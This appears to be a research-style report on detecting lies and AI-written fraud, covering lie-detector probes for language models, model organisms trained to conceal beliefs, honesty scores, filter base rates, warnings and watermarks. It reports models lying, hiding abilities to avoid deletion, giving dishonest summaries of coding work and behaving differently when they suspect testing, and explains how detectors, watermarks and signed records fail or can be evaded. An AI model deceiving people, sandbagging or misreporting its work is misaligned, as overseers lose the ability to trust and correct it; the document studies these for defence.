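Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check that reasoning for signs of lying. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro a model's reasoning and reply but withheld the system prompt, which could have contained an instruction to lie. GPT-5.5 Pro rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a lie. This judge needs no training data, but it can only catch a lie that the reasoning reveals. The researchers did not ask any model to hide its intentions in its reasoning.

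A capable model can also judge a conversation without seeing any private reasoning. Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether the assistant in a transcript had lied. The large open-weight model Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while small models scored near chance. Models did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked "Did you lie?", perhaps because a model playing a role avoids breaking character. These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because some transcripts included the instruction to lie.

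### Lies that come from training

Most of these detectors were trained on models that had been instructed to lie. A model that lies to conceal something it acquired during training is more worrying. Developers have no confirmed example of a highly capable model like this, so researchers build imitations called model organisms.

Cooney and colleagues looked at seven existing families of models meant to lie and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words automatically. The popular base model Llama 3.3 70B also describes itself unreliably. According to the online summary of *Did you lie?*, it claimed on 17% to 27% of questions to have hidden goals or similar behaviour that it had never learned.

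The team therefore trained 13 new model organisms and checked their beliefs indirectly. One had learned that its user was a woman and that it should keep this secret. It used the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, but answered that it had no information when asked whether it knew the user's gender. On new tasks like this, the two versions of the base model acted on the hidden belief 60% and 78% of the time on average. The tasks did not always require the belief, so even a perfect model organism would score below 100%.

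The researchers then compared how well detectors caught these trained-in lies and lies that the same base models were instructed to tell. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
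|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

All three thresholds allowed 1% false alarms on ordinary replies. If that rate held in the test, Apollo Research's probe caught about 71% of instructed lies and 5% of trained-in ones, based on its balanced accuracy. Its AUROC fell much less, so it still tended to score trained-in lies above honest replies, but most of those lies scored below the threshold.

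The judge that read the reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained-in lies. But the researchers had discarded conversations in which the reasoning showed no sign of the hidden belief, which gave this judge an advantage. Such circularity is hard to avoid, because researchers can't prove that a model is lying without first detecting the lie in some other way.

The Did-You-Lie probe worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, when the team gave a model the secret about the user's gender as an instruction. Its failure on the trained version therefore probably comes from the training. The other two detectors did badly on both versions, so the subject of the lie alone may have defeated them.

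Across 31 open-weight models, every detector's accuracy on instructed lies rose with a general measure of the model's capability. Nobody has shown that the same holds for trained-in lies, and it may not hold for every model either. Cooney and colleagues report that probes like Apollo Research's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in an earlier study, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025).

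### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of model lies by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, shows how much detection depends on the kind of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on lies from other collections and tested them on four kinds of lies from Liars' Bench, using the model Mistral Small 3.1. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on half of the examples of each kind and tested it on the other half. They measured the probes' performance by AUROC.

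| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be something it is not, such as human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer when the user has a harmful aim | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge to such a user | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the probes in the last column use the model's response to a follow-up question. Even so, the hidden states clearly contained information that separated lies from honest answers, and the probes trained elsewhere relied on the wrong features. An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe scored the honest answer higher than the lie 87% of the time. Reversing the probe's scores would fix that row but ruin the first, so the operator would have to know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

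Labeling errors may be partly to blame, since Cooney and colleagues found some among the examples with harmful users. But many other studies have found the same pattern. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists features that probes have learned to detect instead of lying, including negation ("is not"), how probable the text is, and writing style. Fine-tuning a whole model as the detector has not solved the problem. Hopkins and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 and raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it was trained on, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out of training.

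More varied training data helps probes on the kinds of statements it includes, but may not help on others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on every kind of statement in the study worked well on all of them, including the flattering lies that other probes missed. This suggests that different lies share some internal signal. But when Hopkins and colleagues added variety and tested on kinds of statements still absent from the training data, performance did not improve.

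Moustafa and colleagues suggest using several specialised probes and choosing between them by context, but the evidence for specialisation is mixed so far. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe trained for a given type of deception ranked among the top three at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

How much these failures matter depends on what the detector is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that a lie detector can be one clue among many in an investigation, from a "strong hope", that it can support a claim about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a particular goal. The results are compatible with the weak hope but fall far short of the strong one, which would require the detector to work on a kind of lie that nobody has yet observed.

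### How often current models lie

On MASK, newer models lie much less than older ones. In March 2025, Ren and colleagues found that ten leading models lied in 27% to 63% of examples, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most honest. Developers now publish such results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card, reports honesty scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Under MASK's scoring, those figures mean lie rates of about 5% to 11%.

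A model that scores well on one honesty test may still be dishonest in other settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also measures how often models give dishonest summaries of coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the rates as 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, which seldom lied on MASK, and 4.6% for the new model. Hopkins and colleagues found similar contrasts among open-weight models. Every model lied in more than 76% of the scenarios that rewarded hiding an ability, such as a chess program facing deletion if it played too well, but in fewer than about 32% of those that tempted it to agree with the user.

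Progress on honesty has not been steady. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false. The company's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception by Mythos 5.1, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring could have detected it.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues note that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which lets dangerous behaviour go unnoticed before release. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

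### Who can use a lie detector

A probe needs a model's hidden states, which a company can record for its own models and anyone can record for an open-weight model. An outside auditor can work from saved conversations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) recovered hidden states and word probabilities by running recorded transcripts through the models that had produced them. The recipient of a scam message cannot do this without knowing which model wrote it and what instructions the model had. The recipient also cannot see the model's reasoning, which is available only to whoever runs the model.

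Follow-up questions need the least access to the model, and Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest them for models that someone else controls, including those used for scams. But their method resets the conversation before each question, which a person chatting on WhatsApp cannot do, and they did not test asking the questions one after another. In the scam compounds described earlier, a worker often stands between the victim and the model and could answer the questions personally.

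The company whose model a scammer uses is better placed to detect lies, since it can run a probe on every reply. The probe could detect a lie only if the model represents the scammer's claim as false. If the model repeats a conspiracy theory, it has probably learned facts that contradict the theory. But if it writes "I am your landlord, and my bank details have changed", it may have no information about the landlord, and therefore no belief that the claim contradicts.

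A model's denial that it is an AI is a more promising target for detection. In tests by Gressel and colleagues, models with a human persona denied being an AI every time, and Moustafa and colleagues' probes were best at detecting the kind of lie that includes false claims about being human. However, a model playing a human character in a game or a novelist's draft also claims to be human, so the provider would need other evidence to tell which conversations had a victim. A scammer who runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids the provider's checks.

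## What it takes for a filter to be reliable

The same fraud filter's error rate may be acceptable for one use and too high for another. Mistakes do the most harm when the filter blocks something, such as a bank payment, because the innocent person may get no chance to object. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, recalls that a single false alarm in McAfee's antivirus software sent millions of PCs into endless restarts in 2010. A warning, such as a phone alert about a caller, can be wrong more often because it leaves the decision to the recipient, as long as people still read it. A filter that ranks reported emails for a security team, with the most suspicious at the top, only has to get the order roughly right.

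Whether a filter is good enough for an action depends on its precision, the share of flagged items that are really targets. If P is the precision, L is the loss that acting on a real fraud prevents, and H is the harm of acting on an innocent item, the action is worthwhile when:

P > H / (H + L)

Suppose that blocking a fraudulent call saves $1,000 on average, and that blocking an honest one costs $200, because some of those calls come from hospitals or employers. Blocking makes sense only if more than about 17% of the flagged calls are fraudulent. A warning might save only $100 on average, because most people ignore it, but cost an honest caller just $1. Warnings would then make sense even if only 1% of the flagged calls were fraudulent.

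### Why most alarms can be false

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all screened items that are really targets. With a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a phone company screens a million calls, of which one in 1,000 is fraudulent. Its filter catches 99% of fraudulent calls and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It therefore flags 990 of the 1,000 fraudulent calls, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 honest calls, so only 9% of the flagged calls are fraudulent. On the figures above, that justifies a warning but not a block. With the same filter, this percentage would be very different if fraud were much more or less common.

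| Fraudulent calls | Frauds flagged | Honest calls flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

If one call in 1,000 is a fraud, catching every fraud would raise the filter's precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To reach 90%, the filter could flag no more than about 110 of every million honest calls, a false alarm rate of about 0.011%.

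Axelsson brought this point into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if software detects every trace, it can raise false alarms on only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. At that false alarm rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only to 58%. The false alarm rate therefore limits how useful such a system can be.

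Showing that a filter's false alarm rate is low takes a lot of data. A tester would need about 27,000 honest calls without a single false alarm to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 0.011%. A test of Pangram on 9,687 human texts produced no false alarms, but the true rate could still be 0.03%. The honest items in a test also have to resemble those the filter will check in use. Pudasaini and colleagues mention that Turnitin, whose software checks student essays, reports a false alarm rate below 1% for whole documents. At a rate of 1%, the software would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million honest essays.

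A score that looks like a probability has the same problem. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" may be the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score that the software has rescaled to a percentage. Even a true probability depends on the base rate in the developers' calibration data. If half of those items were targets, a score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1. When the filter is used where only one item in 1,000 is a target, the same evidence gives a probability of less than 5%.

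### Second checks and ranked queues

Screening in stages is one way to deal with a low base rate. The 10,980 calls that the phone company's filter flagged contain a much higher proportion of fraud than ordinary traffic does. If a second check also has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% on these calls, it flags 980 of the 990 frauds and only 100 of the 9,990 honest calls. Precision rises from 9% to 91%, and the two checks together miss only 20 of the original 1,000 frauds.

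That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the caller's words, an honest but urgent call from a bank may set off both. The second check adds more if it uses different evidence, such as whether the customer has sent money before to the account the caller names.

Employees who report suspicious emails are a first stage of this kind. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that about 12% of a random sample of emails reported by Microsoft staff were malicious, a much higher share than in most inboxes. Bono then asked 167 professional security analysts to sort queues of 25 reported emails. Those who worked without AI caught 79% of the malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails they called malicious really were.

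Other analysts saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, with the emails it flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. Bono calculated that if analysts reviewed only the flagged emails, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the unaided group. About four fifths of the gain came from shortening and ordering the queue, and the rest came from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

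The gain of 6.5 is for an agent that makes no mistakes. The agent made none on the study's 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious. The gain fell to 3.1 when a fifth of the queue was malicious, the agent caught 80% of the malicious emails, and 80% of the emails it flagged were in fact malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but even the lower figure is a large saving. Ranking emails can be useful even when the error rate is too high for automatic blocking.

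### The case that filters must fail

Precision is the share of the people a filter flags who are actually committing fraud, so it doesn't measure how many frauds the filter misses. A separate argument about those missed frauds is that determined attackers will always get through, because they can see or guess the filter's verdicts, each new attempt takes almost no money or effort, and they need to succeed only once.

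The arithmetic looks bad for the defender. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 attempts, that is 63%. For 500, it is more than 99%.

However, attempts are often not independent. A filter that stops one copy of an email will usually stop the next copy too. The table shows what happens when an attacker sends 100 messages and the filter either stops every copy of a given version or lets every copy through.

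| What the attacker sends | Chance that anything passes | Messages delivered if one version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different versions | 63% | 1 |
| 10 versions, 10 copies of each | 10% | 10 |
| 1 version, 100 copies | 1% | 100 |

In every row, one message in 100 gets through on average. Correlation makes the filter's failures rarer but larger. This helps the defender if the attacker has to guess, but it hurts if the attacker can find a version that works and send it to everybody. Language models make it easy to write 100 versions of a message, but different wording does not guarantee that each version has an independent chance of getting through. If the filter responds to a request for gift cards, it may catch all 100.

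The calculation also changes if a provider closes an account after its first flagged message. A fraudster then has a 1% chance of getting the first message through and will probably need a new account for each further try. But with a 1% false alarm rate, an honest person who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, so this rule would close many honest accounts.

Waiting for five flags works much better. The honest sender then has only a 0.3% chance of losing the account over 100 messages, if the false alarms are independent. The fraudster loses their account after about five messages and has a 5% chance of getting anything through before then. Repeated attempts therefore give the defender evidence as well as more chances for the attacker. The rule fails against someone who uses each account once or hijacks accounts with a long honest history, but getting either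 kind of account takes money or effort.

Keeping a filter private makes it harder for an attacker to learn which messages get through. A fraudster who has a copy of the filter can test thousands of versions of a message before sending one that passes. Without a copy, the fraudster has to learn from recipients' responses. If the filter blocks 99% of messages and one recipient in ten clicks on those that arrive, the fraudster gets one click per 1,000 messages. The fraudster learns almost nothing from a message that gets no click, because the probability that the filter blocked it rises only from 99% to 99.1%.

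Secrecy slows an adaptive attacker, but a defender should not count on it for long, because few filters are completely private. An attacker can open an account with the same email provider and send test messages to it, or buy the same commercial product. Attacks developed against one filter can also work on others. In the AgentPhishing experiment, emails refined against six AI agents fooled several others.

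One success is enough for some attacks but not for others. A single stolen password may let an intruder into a company's network, but a fraudster who targets the public needs enough paying victims to cover the cost of the failed attempts. A message that passes the filter still has to convince its reader and lead to a payment that the bank does not stop. A fraud filter can also use evidence other than the wording, so the theoretical limit on telling human from machine writing does not by itself limit how well the filter can detect fraud.

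### What spam filtering achieved

Spam is the best precedent for defenders. Spam filters are imperfect, but they keep email usable by hiding most junk from users and leaving spammers little profit per message. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and said the cost would be much higher without private spending on anti-spam technology.

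By these figures, spammers still earned money despite that success, and everybody else bore costs about 100 times as large. Herley explains why spam is hard to stamp out. Attackers face the same trade-off as a defender who acts on a flag, because approaching someone who won't pay is also a false alarm. But spam costs so little per attempt that the break-even share of paying targets, described earlier, is close to zero, so spammers need very few victims to profit.

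Most other frauds require work on each target, so a filter can do more against them. In one of Herley's examples, one person in ten is a viable target, and a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs. An attacker who is fairly good at choosing targets (AUROC 0.9) does best by attacking about a quarter of the population, which reaches 82% of the viable targets. If viable targets become ten times rarer, the attacker's best strategy reaches only about a third of them, so the number of victims falls by a factor of about 24.

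A filter at the payment stage can hurt the fraudster even more, because the fraudster has already put in the effort by then. If a bank stops nine out of ten fraudulent payments in the same example, the fraudster makes no profit on average, even from victims who are certain to be persuaded, because the gain from the one payment that goes through only offsets the losses from the other nine attempts.

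An imperfect filter can also make tailored phishing emails unprofitable. AI-tailored emails at TU Braunschweig had a 10% click rate, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment worth $136. At those rates, each delivered email earns about 32 cents, while producing one costs about three cents. A filter that stopped just over 90% of these emails would turn the profit into a loss. These inputs are rough and come from different studies, but the calculation shows why attackers may not profit if their emails only occasionally pass the filter.

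The defender's other advantage is that it can see what is happening to millions of people, which an individual fraudster cannot do. Suppose a fraudster sends the same email to a million customers of one provider, one recipient in 1,000 reports it, and the provider blocks it after ten reports. About 10,000 people will have received the email by then, and the other 990,000 will never see it.

Part of that advantage remains against tailored fraud because, even when every message is new, criminals tend to reuse web domains, phone numbers and the accounts that receive the money. A bank can notice that 20 otherwise unconnected customers all paid the same account for the first time in one week.

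Banks also filter payments more strictly when they bear the losses. Since October 2024, UK payment companies have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation for the regulator, found that losses to this fraud over the Faster Payments system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The figure does not separate the effect of better filters from that of other precautions, but it suggests that banks could have been doing more.

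The analogy with spam does not hold when the fraudster can take a large amount from one person. If the average payment in the phishing calculation were $13,600 instead of $136, the filter would have to stop 99.9% of the emails to make them unprofitable. The fraud against Fideuram took about €95 million from one target, so almost any amount of preparation would have been worthwhile. A message written for one person also has no earlier recipients who could have reported it.

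AI conversation also weakens a protection that depends on scammers' limited time. Human scammers lose time replying to people who will never pay, and Herley argues that this is why some of them tell absurd stories about West African riches. Such a story puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay. If an AI system writes the replies, doubters take up little of the scammer's time, so the scammer can use a plausible story even though it attracts more of them. Herley also suggests that defenders could hurt scammers by feeding them false prospects, but this too works less well when replying takes little of the scammer's time.

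### Warnings that people ignore

A filter that only warns depends on people's reactions, which change as the warnings accumulate. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, reviews earlier research on security notifications and reports that most quantitative studies found users dismissing them too often. Some researchers attribute this to habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more often they see it, and others to misunderstandings about what the warning means.

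Low precision probably makes this worse. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations, paper mills and ships would lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false. At 9% precision, a person who investigates ten warnings will typically find one fraud. Attackers can also exploit the problem, since staff used to false alarms may not react to a real one.

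A warning that a bank shows before every payment has a precision no higher than the base rate of fraud. In a survey by a company that sells fraud protection, reported by the financial news site Finextra, only 33% of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. The company has an interest in showing that existing warnings fail, but people may also overstate how carefully they read.

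Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the UK payments regulator, recommends showing fewer warnings and targeting them at risky payments. It argues that untargeted warnings can slow legitimate payments, tire people, and train them to click through by habit. The evidence for this fatigue comes from other kinds of decisions, so the size of the effect in payments is uncertain. The report also suggests that timing matters, because buyers may be more open to doubt while choosing a product than when they are about to pay.

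Targeted warnings can work. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a three-month trial by Abbasi and colleagues with 1,218 employees. Software predicted how likely people were to fall for phishing websites and used the predictions to guide its warnings. Employees who received these warnings made between a sixth and a third as many transactions on such sites as the comparison groups. Warnings are therefore still worth using despite habituation, provided they are used carefully.

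### Trusting whatever gets through

People also draw conclusions from a missing warning. Suppose half of all headlines are false, and fact-checkers examine half of the headlines and label every false one they find. Of 100 headlines, 25 get a label. The remaining 75 include all 50 true ones, so a headline without a label has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50%. A reader is right to trust unlabeled headlines more, but will also be more confident about the 25 false ones that nobody checked.

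*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people take the absence of a warning as a sign that a headline is accurate. In the first experiment, 5,271 participants judged 24 headlines, and some participants saw a "disputed" label on half of the false ones. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised the perceived accuracy of unlabeled false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229, a very small effect but about a quarter the size of the drop for labeled ones.

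The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and used a much more obvious "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. With no stamps, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With stamps, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped false headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

The stamps still reduced sharing overall, to an average of about 21% across all the false headlines. If the two effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have increased overall sharing. The effects would probably change, though, because readers should infer less from a missing stamp when they know fact-checkers examine few stories.

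When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped verified headlines "TRUE", people no longer gave unstamped headlines extra credibility, and were slightly less willing to share them than when no headlines were stamped. A mail or phone filter cannot easily copy this, because it has no way to verify most honest messages. It could still display a notice that the absence of a warning means only that the filter found nothing wrong.

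Labels that describe one property, such as whether an image is AI-generated, can also lead people to infer another, such as whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people social media posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Some participants saw "AI-Generated" labels on the images. The labels made them slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but also less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones.

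Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The pattern is consistent with people treating a label about machine origin as a judgment about truth. Accurate origin detection can therefore make people more vulnerable to an ordinary lie, such as a real photograph with a false caption. About three quarters of the participants who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms.

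Professionals also relax when software clears something. Bono changed the agent's verdict on some emails to see how analysts would react to its mistakes. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who worked without the agent. When it wrongly flagged an honest email as malicious, 54% agreed, compared with 48% who made the same mistake without the agent. That second difference could easily be due to chance.

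Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails that the agent clears, because they will mostly agree with the agent anyway. Skipping this review saves time, but any attack the agent misses then goes uncaught. Analysts who saw no verdict caught most of the same attacks, so a company could have analysts check a random sample of cleared emails without showing them the agent's verdict. This would also let the company estimate how often the agent misses an attack.

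### When the machine says "lie"

Most people are reluctant to accuse someone of lying, partly because a false accusation harms both sides. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether an algorithm's prediction changes that. They asked 2,040 people in the US to judge whether a written statement about someone's weekend plans was true. Each person judged one statement, knowing that half of all the statements were lies. Judges earned a bonus for a correct answer, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

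The researchers' algorithm was right 67% of the time. It flagged 81% of the lies but also 47% of the true statements. Without it, judges did no better than chance and accused only 19% of the writers. When all the judges saw the algorithm's results, they accused 30% of the writers and their accuracy rose to 56%. They accused 40% of the writers whose statements the algorithm had flagged.

Another group could buy the verdict for five pence, and about a third did. When the algorithm's verdict was "lie", these buyers accused 85% of the writers. To test whether this was because suspicious people are more likely to ask for a verdict, the researchers let a further group request one and then told them it was unavailable. Those who asked accused 28% of the writers and those who didn't ask accused 21%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the increase among buyers therefore seems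 to come from receiving the verdict, though people who ask for one may also be more willing to follow it.

The stakes were low, and judges never had to face the person they accused, so people may be more careful about accusing a colleague or partner. The experiment also gave the algorithm an unusually favourable base rate. With half of the statements false, 63% of its "lie" verdicts were correct. If only one statement in 100 were a lie, then out of 10,000 statements the same algorithm would flag 81 of the 100 lies and about 4,660 true statements, and fewer than 2% of its accusations would be correct.

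## Watermarks, signed records and identity checks

An organisation that must keep false accusations rare can look for evidence that something is genuine instead of evidence that it is fake. Detectors have to keep up with new kinds of fakes whenever generators improve, but a genuine source is a known party that can cooperate, for example by signing its files or answering its phone. However, much honest material comes without such evidence, and the checker then learns little about it.

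Schnell connects this approach to the mathematics of detection. The smallest possible error depends on how much two sources differ in what an observer can see, so people who need a more reliable answer can change what the observer sees. A watermark deliberately makes machine text differ from human text. A signed record adds evidence about a file's history to the file. Questioning a person produces new evidence.

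### How a text watermark works

A language model usually has several acceptable candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one partly at random. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the provider holds a secret key. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to mark a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary. The selection looks random to anyone without the key. The software then raises the score of every marked token by a fixed amount before the model chooses.

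The bonus has a large effect only when more than one next word is plausible. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, only "grey" is marked, and the bonus multiplies the odds of a marked word by 7. The probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 87.5%. But if the model gives "Mathematica" a 99.9% probability of being the next word in the title of Newton's *Principia*, the bonus lowers that probability only to about 99.3%, even if every alternative is marked.

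The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It works out which words were marked at each step and counts how many of them the text contains. If k of the T words are marked, the test statistic is:

z = (k − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of marked words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 words, the key marks half of the vocabulary at each step (γ = 0.5), and 130 of the words are marked. Chance would give about 100, so the excess is 30. The typical variation is √50, or about 7.1, so z ≈ 4.2. Someone writing without the key would produce 130 or more marked words only about once in 75,000 texts.

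This calculation gives watermark detectors an advantage over detectors of unmarked text, whose makers can learn the false alarm rate only by testing them on many human texts. But the calculation assumes that each word is an independent trial, which isn't true when a text repeats a phrase, because the same preceding words produce the same marks each time.

The strength of the evidence depends on length. In each row below, 65% of the words are marked.

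| Words in the text | Marked words | z | Chance of at least as many without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 0.18% |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 0.0013% |

Editing weakens the evidence too. If someone rewrites half of the 200-word text, about 115 words will still be marked. That gives a z of 2.1, a score that about one in 50 texts without a watermark would also reach. Scattered edits affect more than the words they replace, because each new word also changes which of the following words count as marked.

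### SynthID and Claude's watermark

Favouring marked words can make a model's writing slightly less natural. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, avoids most of this problem by running a tournament between candidate words. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities, and the key determines which one it uses. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance of being drawn. Both draws are "grey" 25% of the time, and the draws differ 50% of the time, so if the key ranks "grey" higher, that word appears 75% of the time. The ranking depends on the preceding words and puts each word first equally often, so over many sentences both words appear as often as they would without the watermark.

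Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude models use a version of Google's method, and reports no effect on quality in the company's own tests.

Some critics argue that any influence on word choice makes writing worse. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts. She says the drafters discussed a threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Claude's watermark applies to texts above that length, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking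 method make Claude’s responses worse?* (2026). The threshold protects the quality of short answers but excludes many phishing emails and most of the messages in a romance scam.

Google also uses the name SynthID for its watermarks in images, audio and video. For images, a neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels after the picture is finished. It spreads the watermark across the whole picture, so a cropped piece still carries it. By 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

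Detecting Claude's watermark shows only that Claude probably chose some of the words in a text. Anthropic says the test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Light proofreading may leave no detectable watermark, because nearly all the words are still the human writer's, but a translation carries the watermark throughout. If Claude translated an honest letter to a landlord and a fraudster's email, both would therefore carry the same watermark.

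Someone who receives a suspicious email cannot yet run this test. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the text detector is in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that have to check their own output. Anyone can use a separate free tool that reads the signed records Claude attaches to files.

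### Signed provenance records

Those records follow C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Cameras, photo editors and AI generators can write them. The software that creates a file computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. It then writes a record of where the file came from, signs the record and the hash with a private cryptographic key, and attaches the result to the file. A viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key and computes the hash again. If someone has altered the file since it was signed, the hashes will not match. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry describing the change.

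A valid signature is strong evidence of which key signed a record, because forging one without the private key is practically impossible. It is not evidence that the content is true, and Schnell adds that it does not prove the recorded history is complete either. A camera can produce a valid record for a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake, for a staged scene, or for a real scene that someone later publishes with a false caption.

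The viewer also needs a reason to trust the signer. A fraudulent company can sign its own advertisements, just as the owner of a lookalike web domain can pass every email authentication check. Signed records are most useful when the source is already known and the only doubt is whether a file came from it. For instance, a bank could sign its videos so that customers can recognise imitations.

Signed records can also protect authentic material. A politician will find it harder to dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake if the camera signed it on the day of the event. This protection will remain patchy as long as most cameras and phones do not sign what they record.

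### Lost, forged and missing marks

Signed records are easy to remove, even by accident. Taking a screenshot, re-saving a file or converting it to another format can strip them out. Watermarks last longer because they are part of the content, but a thorough paraphrase or a translation by another model destroys text watermarks. In audio, programs that use neural networks to compress or clean up sound can remove the watermarks that current tools add after recording. A voice clone may pass through such programs on an ordinary call, without any action by the fraudster.

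Anthropic warns that text from six of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

People can also use watermarks to attribute text to the wrong source. If a forger inserts the word "not" into a long watermarked answer about a medicine, the watermark remains almost intact, and the model appears to have given dangerous advice. Someone could have a model rephrase a politician's authentic statement, then present the watermark as proof that the statement was machine-made. An attacker who collects enough watermarked text may be able to estimate which words the key makes more likely and imitate the pattern without the key.

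The largest gap in watermarking is models that anyone can download, because whoever runs such a model controls the software that picks its words and can leave the watermark out. The small models that generated the phishing emails for TU Braunschweig ran on private hardware, and criminals can run models the same way.

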